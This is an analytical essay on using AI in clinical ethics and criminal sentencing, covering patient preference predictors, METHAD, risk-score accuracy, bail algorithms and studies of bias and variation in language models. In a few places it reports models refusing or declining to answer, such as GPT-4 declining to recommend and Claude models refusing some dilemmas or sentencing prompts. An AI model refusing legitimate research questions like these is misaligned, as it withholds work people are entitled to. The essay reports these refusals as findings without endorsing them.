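A better version of the argument is that when reasonable people disagree about the value of another month on a ventilator, the patient's own view should prevail, because it is his life. But this supports leaving the decision to the patient, or whoever speaks for him, rather than to anyone else, including the physician and the ethics committee. If a program could reliably predict how he would have weighed his chances, the argument would also count in favour of using it.

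### Deliberation and reasons

A clinical ethics consultation produces advice, but it also helps families work out what the patient would want. A patient's daughter may not know what her father would want until somebody asks how he spoke about his own brother's last illness. For this reason, many researchers now want advance care planning to centre on conversation between patients, proxies and clinicians. A model that makes a recommendation before anyone has spoken to the daughter does so without the information she would have remembered.

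Software can also help people to deliberate. Starke and colleagues suggest that a medical system might prompt physicians to justify their judgements, or treat a disagreement between physician and machine as a sign of uncertainty and a reason to re-examine both judgements. Whether a team would really deliberate after seeing a recommendation is an empirical question. If deliberation is valuable only because it improves decisions, the argument holds only where it does improve them. Someone might instead hold that the daughter has a right to take part even when her contribution changes nothing. That argument doesn't depend on better decisions, but it gives her a part in the discussion and not necessarily the final decision, just as committees often consult people who have no vote.

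A related argument is that anyone who gives moral advice should be able to defend it. The daughter can ask a consultant why he recommends withdrawal, tell him that he has misunderstood her father, and see whether he changes his mind. METHAD, an experimental ethics adviser, returns only a number between zero and one. Language models, however, can give reasons at any length, and Moor's test of a computer's competence was the quality of its justifications.

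A model's fluent justification may have little to do with how it reached its recommendation. People also invent reasons after the fact, and a good reason is no worse for coming from a machine, so the daughter can consider it on its merits. But she can't hold the machine accountable for it. As in the courtroom, someone has to answer for the decision, and that person needs to have accepted the reason as her own. The argument therefore supports having a human make the decision more strongly than it supports having a human give the advice.

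### A claim to be heard by a person

Susienka's argument about recognition applies to doctors as well as judges. A patient who is deciding whether to refuse treatment may want to tell his fears to someone who understands them as a person who will also die. A program would not give him that, even if it asked all the right questions.

A right to be heard by a person does not by itself establish a right to have a person decide. A patient on a ventilator may be unable to speak to anyone, and a nurse or chaplain can listen to his daughter without deciding anything. Patients may also want to waive a right to a human decision. Some care most about sparing their relatives the burden of choosing, and would gladly let a program do it. Waiver is easier to accept in clinical ethics than in sentencing, because a patient has authority over his own treatment, while a sentence also concerns the victim and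 the public.

### Which arguments are common

*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reasons scholars have given for and against this use. Searches in September 2022 led to 44 publications, of which 20 were commentaries and only one was based on empirical research. The review groups the reasons under the four standard principles of medical ethics, an added fifth principle (explicability), and a category for the rest.

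| Principle | Reasons for using AI | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Incapacitated patients more often get the treatment they would want | Reduces a person to correlations, and may predict no better than relatives do |
| Beneficence (doing good) | Gives reliable information, and reaches small hospitals that have no ethics service | Can be wrong in the individual case, and lacks empathy and a grasp of context |
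| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | Relieves surrogates of stress | Adds stress when it contradicts them, and lets clinicians' ethical skills decline |
| Justice | Reduces bias in choosing patients, for example for major surgery | Repeats existing bias, and lets hospitals favour their own budgets |

Autonomy was by far the most frequent concern on both sides, partly because of which tools the scholars were discussing. The 44 publications concerned five tools, but the patient preference predictor and METHAD accounted for most of the reasons. Only METHAD existed, and its developers had left justice out of it. Few publications raised concerns about opaque "black box" systems. A later review, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), covered 16 publications on predictors that use AI and found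 more arguments against them than for them. Neither review graded the arguments for quality, so the counts don't show which side has the stronger case.

Benzinger and colleagues also found almost nothing in the literature about how people interact with the machine. Writers in this field could give a surrogate the final decision without asking whether she would use that authority. They could not say whether a machine would improve on human ethics support, because there is no agreed measure of the quality of that support.

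### Two kinds of patient preference predictor

The patient preference predictor is the hardest case for anyone who wants to reserve these decisions for humans, because its supporters also appeal to respect for the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues described an early version, using the example of a seventy-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. A clinician enters his condition and characteristics into a computer, which looks up what similar people say they would want. If 90 per cent of them would refuse antibiotics, that is evidence that he would too.

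Annette Rid and David Wendler made a formal proposal in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted large surveys to record people's circumstances, values and experiences, along with their choices in imagined medical situations. A statistical model would use the correlations between these characteristics and choices to estimate the probability that a new patient would accept a given treatment.

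*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model on the patient's own data instead. Developers would start with a general language model and train it further on his emails, blog posts, health records and recorded conversations with doctors, ideally with permission he gave while well. They could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often in training. Staff could then ask the model which treatment he would probably want, how sure he would be, and how far he would want his family involved. If he was unlike other people of his age and background, this model might detect that when a population model would not.

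### How well relatives and predictors do

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking a person who still has capacity what she would want in an imagined emergency, and separately asking her surrogate to guess her answer. Shalowitz and colleagues draw on a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, in which surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference. Several studies found that physicians did worse. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a similar median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

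Relatives also tend to overestimate how well they know a person's wishes. Meier and colleagues compared the answers of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over with those of their partners. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent guessed correctly, yet more than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. The more confident respondents were, however, right more often.

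Such percentages can mislead when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. The surrogates identified one of the five who did not. A stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.

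Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this scenario, patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement.

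A crude rule can predict patients' wishes as well as their families can. Shalowitz and colleagues built a trial predictor from opinion research on the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if he has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it if his chance is lower. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. But the rule uses no information about the individual, so it makes the same prediction for everyone in a given scenario. Its errors therefore all fall on patients with unusual wishes, whom a relative has at least some chance of recognising.

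*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first predictor built with machine learning, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing. Three models, each given a different amount of personal information, predicted whether participants would want resuscitation after their heart or breathing stopped, and all did better than the participants' partners. The best model was right 70.6 per cent of the time. In the sample that Meier and colleagues drew from the same survey, 63.3 per cent wanted resuscitation, so always guessing "yes" would have been right almost as often. The question also concerned participants' current state of health, which is very different from two weeks of unconsciousness.

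Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and formally tested the language-model version. They are encouraged by a study that simulated 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, the simulations would have been right about 68 per cent of the time, not 85.

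All these studies use the stated wishes of people who can still speak, because unconscious patients cannot say what they want now. Even a perfect record of a patient's past wishes might be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

### Does respect favour the better predictor?

Under substituted judgement, the daughter has authority because she is supposed to know what her father would have chosen. If a future predictor clearly outperformed families at this, respect for him would seem to require following it, just as it would require following a letter he had left. Some writers conclude that an accurate and less biased predictor should replace the family. Shalowitz and colleagues also considered two milder uses, informing the surrogate and letting people choose in advance between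 a surrogate and a predictor. They saw that the choice among these uses depends on whether the treatment a patient receives matters more than who decides on it.

One reply is that a prediction is not a choice. Knowing that a friend would have agreed to lend you his car does not mean that he agreed. This is true, but the daughter's answer is not her father's choice either, so the reply gives no reason to prefer her to the software. It does favour having patients decide more for themselves in advance. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that the predictor draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve while still able to, making the prediction a choice. People could also choose how the prediction is made, since someone might accept one based on a questionnaire but object to one based on old social media posts.

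It is also unclear what the software should predict. A man who is terrified of needles might have refused an injected drug that his own values favoured. Earp and colleagues think that the software should follow his deeper values. But somebody then has to decide which of his refusals came only from fear, and a test that compares predictions with people's stated choices would count a prediction that he would accept the drug as an error.

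Another reply is that a statistical prediction can match a patient's choice without being based on the patient's reasons. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports the complaint that treatment decisions should reflect the individual's values, not correlations with race, age or social class. Perhaps the father dreaded long ventilation because he had watched his brother die that way. A population predictor might reach the same answer from his age and education, but he would think those irrelevant.

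Earp and colleagues respond that this holds software to a higher standard than people. If a relative correctly reports that the patient would refuse, nobody objects that she doesn't know why. The comparison is not quite fair, because the relative is passing on something he told her, while a correlation isn't based on anything he said. The personalised version is closer to the relative's report, since it might find an old email in which he wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. The daughter could then judge whether he still felt that way. Used like this, the tool would search his papers for evidence and leave the decision to her. But a model with too little material about him may default to the most common view in its original training data, and so give a population prediction in his writing style.

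The last reply is that families have interests of their own, since the daughter will live with the decision for years. Earp and colleagues point out that the law in many places gives relatives no independent claim over a patient's treatment, and that most patients care about their families anyway, so deep conflicts may be uncommon. But a major theme of the interviews in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, and the other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being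 than to his preferences. A more accurate prediction of preferences would not answer the question that many families are trying to settle.

It is doubtful that patients want their families in charge regardless of accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. Family interests also offer little guidance when the family is divided. Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor might help in that case, but it would have to be considerably more accurate than one that only informs a united family, because following it would mean overruling someone who knew her.

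### The man on the ventilator

The team should first settle what it can about the prognosis. The physician who thinks 4 per cent is too low may have evidence, and the others cannot determine by moral argument whether he is right. They also need to know the man's chance of recovering his mind, which the model did not provide. If one in four survivors did so, his chance would be 1 per cent, and the trial rule of Shalowitz and colleagues would predict that he wants treatment to continue. But when a scenario gave the odds only in words, the rule predicted refusal if the words were negative, so describing the same man's chance as "1 per cent" or "very unlikely" could produce opposite predictions. In the Swiss sample, 94.6 per cent would forgo life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack if physicians thought them unlikely to regain capacity.

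Decisions in intensive care also come in sequence. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) describes a woman on a ventilator whose children must decide about dialysis now and may soon have to decide about a feeding tube and a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for breathing. The man of seventy might have accepted another week on the ventilator but not another three months. His daughter can agree to a week and then reconsider, whereas a predictor that estimates only whether he would accept ventilation cannot give that answer. *Patient preference predictors revisited* similarly criticizes models that ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships.

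If the predictor indicates that the father would want treatment withdrawn and his daughter hesitates, she may feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that clinicians already expect families to give evidence for their views, and that families could decline to use the tool. Declining will help her only if she can do it before she sees the prediction. After two weeks at the bedside, she may find a confident statement worded as her father would have put it harder to reject than a doctor's opinion. Her review could then be a formality, even though everyone on the team believed the decision was hers.

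If the patient had no relatives or close friends, the decision would probably fall to clinicians who had never heard him speak. The case for giving the predictor a great deal of weight would then be strongest, because the alternative would be the judgment of strangers.

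## How machines perform on their own in sentencing and clinical ethics

Some arguments for leaving the final decision to humans depend on how well machines perform. In sentencing, researchers can check part of a tool's work against court records of later convictions. In clinical ethics they have no such check, so they mostly compare the machine's answers with those of ethicists or physicians.

### How well risk scores rank offenders

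Researchers usually summarize how well a risk assessment instrument predicts reoffending with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A tool that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5, and one that ranked every reoffender above every non-reoffender would get 1.

Suppose a court releases seven offenders whom a risk tool has scored. The three who reoffend had scores of 8, 6 and 3, and the four who do not had scores of 7, 4, 2 and 1. This gives 12 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The reoffender with 8 outscores all four non-reoffenders, the one with 6 outscores three, and the one with 3 outscores two. The tool therefore ranks 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

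Few sentencing tools do better than that. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies of 11 tools, with almost 600,000 participants. In independent studies of more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Studies that had small samples or were co-written by a tool's developers tended to overstate the tool's performance. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports similar figures. Six pretrial tools had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. An older analysis covering thirteen countries found AUCs of about 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. Even at the top of these ranges, a tool puts about one pair in four in the wrong order.

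The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool doubled everyone's stated risk, from 10 to 20 per cent and from 30 to 60, its AUC would stay the same, but the court would receive very different probabilities. Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision would require checking that stated risks match actual rates, and Fazel's team found that most validation studies did not report this check. Most also omitted false positive and false negative rates, which Ryberg's comparison of tools requires, and most had a high risk of bias.

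Reoffending is also hard to measure. Studies usually count new arrests or convictions, but many crimes lead to neither. Arrests also depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they suspect. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* uses convictions for this reason, while acknowledging that they miss undetected crimes. Courts record missed hearings more completely, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict failure to appear. Those predictions help with bail decisions, but a sentencing judge wants to know about future crimes.

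A tool can treat two groups equally by one measure but not by another. For example, a tool might assess 100 offenders from each of two groups that reoffend at different rates. In both groups, it labels 60 per cent of future reoffenders "high risk", and 60 per cent of the people with that label reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Future reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
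| Labelled high risk, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high risk, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A "high risk" label means the same thing in both groups, yet a person who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to receive it in the first group. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, an imperfect tool can't equalise all of these figures, and a legislature can't decide which measure of fairness to prefer by collecting more data. Most validation studies test only whether the label means the same thing across groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a review of 11 studies found pretrial tools broadly comparable across racial groups on that measure, although three of the studies found that the tools predicted less well for defendants of colour.

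Most of these tools add up points, as the Virginia worksheet does, using weights from older statistical methods, so they are not AI in the current sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one working system based on more advanced machine learning, which belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations have given mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime any better, perhaps because a short list of facts such as age and criminal record contains few complicated patterns. A program that could read the whole case file would have much more information to use.

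### Outcomes that nobody sees

Validation studies can observe people's behavior only after a court or prison has released them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from decisions made under the system it is meant to improve. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the judge sends the Virginia woman to prison, nobody will learn whether she would have committed another fraud on probation. Her record after release can't settle this, because she will be older by then and prison may have changed her.

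Assuming that a woman imprisoned for fraud would have behaved, if released, like women with the same score who got probation can make the tool's lenient recommendations look safer than they are. The judge may have imprisoned her for a reason that the score leaves out, such as credible evidence that she was already planning another fraud. Imprisoned offenders would then be more dangerous than released offenders with the same score. The assumption would do less harm if the judge was reacting to something irrelevant, such as how she dressed, but the records seldom show the judge's reason.

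The omitted payoff problem arises because judges may have aims other than preventing reoffending. To show that a tool predicts better than a judge, a researcher needs the judge's predictions, but court records contain only her sentences. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may have overestimated the risk, or she may have estimated it correctly and decided that stealing from forty pensioners deserves prison anyway. In the second case, it would be a mistake to count her sentence as a failed prediction.

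Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by asking people only to predict. In an experiment that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published in 2018, lay volunteers read short descriptions of defendants and did about as well as COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the volunteers probably did this well because they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges don't get that feedback, and volunteers in later experiments did considerably worse without it. Even those volunteers had an easier task than judges, because they saw only a few relevant facts, always in the same format, while judges also have to read police reports and victims' statements. None of the volunteers was a judge, so the experiments are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how well courts do it.

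### Bail in New York

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known attempt to solve both problems with real court records. Their 2018 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, compared an algorithm with the New York judges who decide whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. The algorithm built a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, to predict which defendants would commit what the researchers called crime, which mostly meant failing to appear in court.

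The omitted payoff problem is smaller for bail because the law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested, not what the defendant deserved. A judge's decision to jail someone before trial is therefore closer to a prediction than a prison sentence is, though not identical to one.

To address the selective labels problem, the researchers used the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because cases are assigned at random, the two judges' defendants are alike on average. The researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose later behaviour they know, and let the algorithm choose the ten riskiest for jail. That leaves 80 people free, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer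 of these 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the additional ten people to jail better than the strict judge did.

This comparison never requires guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. A guess is needed when the algorithm would release someone whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under several assumptions about what the judges had seen that wasn't in the data.

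In simulations, the algorithm's choices could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no increase in the number of people in jail, or reduce the jail population by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime, though a court could not achieve both reductions in full. The algorithm could also make these gains while reducing racial disparities. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent, and stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and were too severe with low-risk people who faced a serious one.

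The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. This counts against the argument from individual judgement, because such a model captures a judge's general habits and leaves out whatever she noticed about the particular defendant. If her impressions of individuals had improved her decisions, removing them should have made the results worse. Binns could fairly reply that he was defending individual justice and not prediction, but then his argument has little bearing on bail.

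Several reasons weigh against applying these numbers to sentencing. They come from a simulation, and no court released anybody on the algorithm's advice. A missed hearing is also much less harmful than most of the crimes that sentencing judges hope to prevent. Most importantly, the study works because bail judges were not supposed to consider what defendants deserve, whereas a judge who sentences the woman for fraud must do so. At most, the study can show that a machine might handle one part of the sentencing decision better.

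In 2024 Ashesh Rambachan reached a more cautious conclusion from the same data. He made weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20 per cent of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he found that an algorithm improves outcomes if it takes over only the decisions where judges err systematically. If it takes over every decision, whether outcomes improve depends on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

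The success of an algorithm built for one study is also poor evidence that the tools courts use work well. In a separate study, the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, produced more errors than judges made without it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations of Virginia's worksheet to divert offenders from prison. They found shorter sentences, fewer people incarcerated and slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumed that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score, so the doubt about selective labels applies to it too. Even if its results are right, deciding whether the change would be an improvement requires an answer to Ryberg's open question of how many avoided prison terms are worth one more crime.

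### Language models as judges

Unlike risk scores, language models can propose a sentence or a ruling. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that earlier researchers had given to federal judges and law students. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and which ruling the law supported. Mousicos (2025) reports for Tech.co that GPT-4o followed precedent over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the students. A sympathetic defendant swayed the federal judges 65 per cent of the time, but this figure measures something different and is not directly comparable with the other two. GPT-4o still followed precedent when Posner and Saran then urged it to consider justice beyond the law.

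Whether GPT-4o did better than the judges depends on what one wants from a judge. If sympathy is a bias, the model was less biased. But experienced judges may have learned when applying the law strictly produces a bad result, and the students, who had no such experience, behaved more like the model. Sentencing also leaves more room for the defendant's circumstances than an appeal on a point of law, so a model that ignored the brother's story in the fraud case would be sentencing badly.

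*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study from Haifa, compared the sentences that language models proposed in real criminal cases with those the courts had imposed. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were similarly severe. The models also agreed with one another and gave consistent answers across repeated runs. The researchers suggest that such models could help judges find inconsistent sentences. This is a sensible use, because a large gap between the model's sentence and the court's would be a reason to look at the case again. The match is weaker evidence that a machine could sentence well because, as Ryberg argued, a program that copies the courts will also copy their mistakes.

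A model can be consistent and still react to things that should not matter. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects judgements of guilt. It used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, with 720 trials each under the basic instructions. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 120 people in an earlier experiment, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. When the models and people gave a single rating at the end, the averages were as follows.

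| | Evidence of innocence last | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 both gave more weight to whatever they read last, as people did, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. When the researchers asked for an interim rating halfway through, the difference between the two reading orders widened to 1.77 points for people, 1.80 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-5.2. In GPT-4o, an interim rating also raised the final rating whichever passage came first. A court that asked GPT-4o for a preliminary screening before the full assessment could therefore have made defendants look guiltier.

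Bessis and colleagues tried to remove the effects by telling the models to act as legal experts, to work carefully, or to be ready to justify their answers. None of these instructions worked reliably. In GPT-4o, only the instruction to work carefully clearly reduced the effect of order, and only by about a third of a point. They rightly conclude that courts should not treat language models as free of bias. But a conditional argument for leaving the final decision to humans requires machines to be worse than people, and on this test GPT-5.2 was steadier than a group that included professional judges. The test used ratings of guilt, so the results may not hold for the length of a sentence.

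*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) asked models for sentences. In one invented case, the defendant, either a doctor or a receptionist, had embezzled money from patients. In earlier research with people, defendants in prestigious jobs had received sentences about eight months longer. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist. For ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was roughly three months or less, sometimes with the doctor receiving the longer sentence and sometimes the receptionist. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable sentence. With only ten valid answers per version, the smaller differences may be chance. The variation within a single model is harder to dismiss. In a capital case, ratings of how likely a death sentence should be ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10 on identical facts, so a model can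 look fair on average and still treat individual defendants inconsistently.

### How METHAD works

METHAD is the clearest example of software that makes moral recommendations, because its developers explained how it works in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022). They built it around three of the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for autonomy. They left out justice because there is no agreed theory of how to share medical resources fairly, so users must consider costs and other patients without its help.

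METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts in which each connection has a strength and a direction. It turns a case into a recommendation in four steps.

1. Staff answer up to twenty questions, if possible together with the patient. They enter the patient's present health, how much the treatment might lengthen or improve his life, and how likely this is. They do the same for possible harms. Other questions concern his capacity to decide, his attitude to risk, and whether he would prefer a longer life or a better one.
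2. Each answer becomes a number attached to a concept in the map. The map has 21 concepts and 54 connections. For example, decisional capacity has a positive connection to autonomy, and a fall in quality of life has a negative connection to non-maleficence.
3. Every concept multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of their connections, adds the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.
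4. The values pass through the map again and again until they stop changing. One last concept then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

In symbols, the third step is:

new value = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …)

Here each *a* is the current value of a concept that feeds into this one, each *w* is the strength of its connection, and *f* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the patient is a fully capable adult, so that capacity and legal age both have the value 1, and their connections to autonomy have strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 1.3, and a standard S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns this into about 0.79. Autonomy then passes 0.79 on to the concepts that depend on it, including whether to follow the patient's wishes. (The strengths in this example are invented.)

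Most of the autonomy questions would have unhelpful answers for the man on the ventilator, because he has no capacity and no advance directive, and his daughter is unsure of his wishes. When nothing is known of a patient's wishes, Meier and colleagues intend METHAD to rely on beneficence and non-maleficence alone. The recommendation would then depend largely on his four per cent chance of survival and on a number someone enters for the quality of life he might recover. The physicians who disagree about whether such a life is worth prolonging would probably disagree about that number too.

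The developers used a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution, to set the connection strengths. It began with random sets of strengths and kept those that produced recommendations closest to the recorded answers. It then combined these sets, made random changes and repeated the process. The recorded answers were for 69 cases from published collections. Where a collection gave no solution, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach.

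To test METHAD, the team repeatedly trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, counting any value of 0.5 or more as approval. It agreed with the textbooks and ethicists in 92 per cent of the cases it had trained on and 75 per cent of the new ones. Each test involved about 23 new cases, of which it got roughly 17 right. The 0.5 cutoff makes the 75 per cent figure somewhat rough. An output of 0.45 counts as an error when the ethicists' value was 0.6, but an output of 0.55 counts as a success when their value was 1, even though the first two values are much closer.

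METHAD made its worst errors when a competent patient refused a treatment that would greatly benefit him, as a Jehovah's Witness might refuse a blood transfusion. It leaned much too far towards treating him against his will. In most of its training cases, treatment was right when it offered a large benefit at little risk. METHAD had learned to weigh autonomy against benefit, but most ethicists think a competent refusal should settle the matter. The team reduced the problem by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. They could do this because they already knew which answer they wanted. If a dilemma had divided the ethicists, the team could not have told whether METHAD had made a mistake.

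### Chatbots and ethical dilemmas

In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) compares how chatbots and METHAD, which he helped create, work, but does not score their performance. Ethicists can inspect the meanings of METHAD's concepts, and it always gives a number. Chatbots can give reasons in words, but these may not be the reasons that produced the answer. Meier would like one tool that gives both a definite recommendation and a verbal justification, and would leave real decisions to people for now.

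Meier's main example of a chatbot's failings comes from 2023, when other researchers gave ChatGPT, using GPT-4, the case of a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section that her obstetrician thought necessary. In his reading, the reply treated overriding her refusal for her own sake as morally equivalent to overriding it for the baby's sake. A competent patient's refusal is normally decisive when only her own life is at stake, whereas the baby's interests at least raise a further question. METHAD mishandled the same kind of refusal, although it works in an entirely different way. GPT-4 also declined to recommend a course of action, which Meier describes as common among commercial chatbots.

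Newer models do give a definite answer when a user insists on one. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas about clinical practice, medical technology, research and public health. They asked five models to answer each dilemma three times with yes or no, where "yes" meant approving the proposed action. The models gave a valid answer in 897 of 900 attempts. The other three were refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5, all on the same dilemma.

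| Model | "Yes" answers | Same answer in all three runs | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 51 of 60 cases | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 59 of 59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 57 of 60 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 54 of 60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16.7% | 60 of 60 | 0.80 |

Two models picked at random give the same answer to a randomly chosen case 79.0 per cent of the time. Models that said yes at these rates would agree about 53 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.55. The five models were not unanimous in 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered. In 13 of these, only Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, differed from the rest, so the other four gave the same answer in 45 of the 59 cases. That is fairly high agreement, but in about a quarter of the dilemmas the advice would have depended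 on which of those four models a hospital used.

Stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether a model would change its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro typically reported the highest confidence and changed its answer in six cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the lowest and never changed. A system that refers cases to a human only when the model reports low confidence could therefore miss unstable answers. Models also sometimes gave the same answer for different reasons. The researchers compared the models' reasons in seven cases where all five had answered no, and the main justification differed materially in two.

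Mitsuyama and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so their study measures how much the models vary, not how good they are. Half the dilemmas were 18 words or shorter, which is far less information than a clinical ethics consultation would draw on. No trained clinical ethicist helped write the dilemmas.

Models also vary when the difficulty is mainly medical. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six systems four hospital cases on which doctors often differ, such as when to restart a blood thinner after a bleed. The systems were GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical model. Their recommendations differed in all four cases and split three against three in two of them. Some systems' recommendations changed in two of five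 runs. None of the responses mentioned that reasonable doctors differ on the case, so a physician who asked once would have had no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

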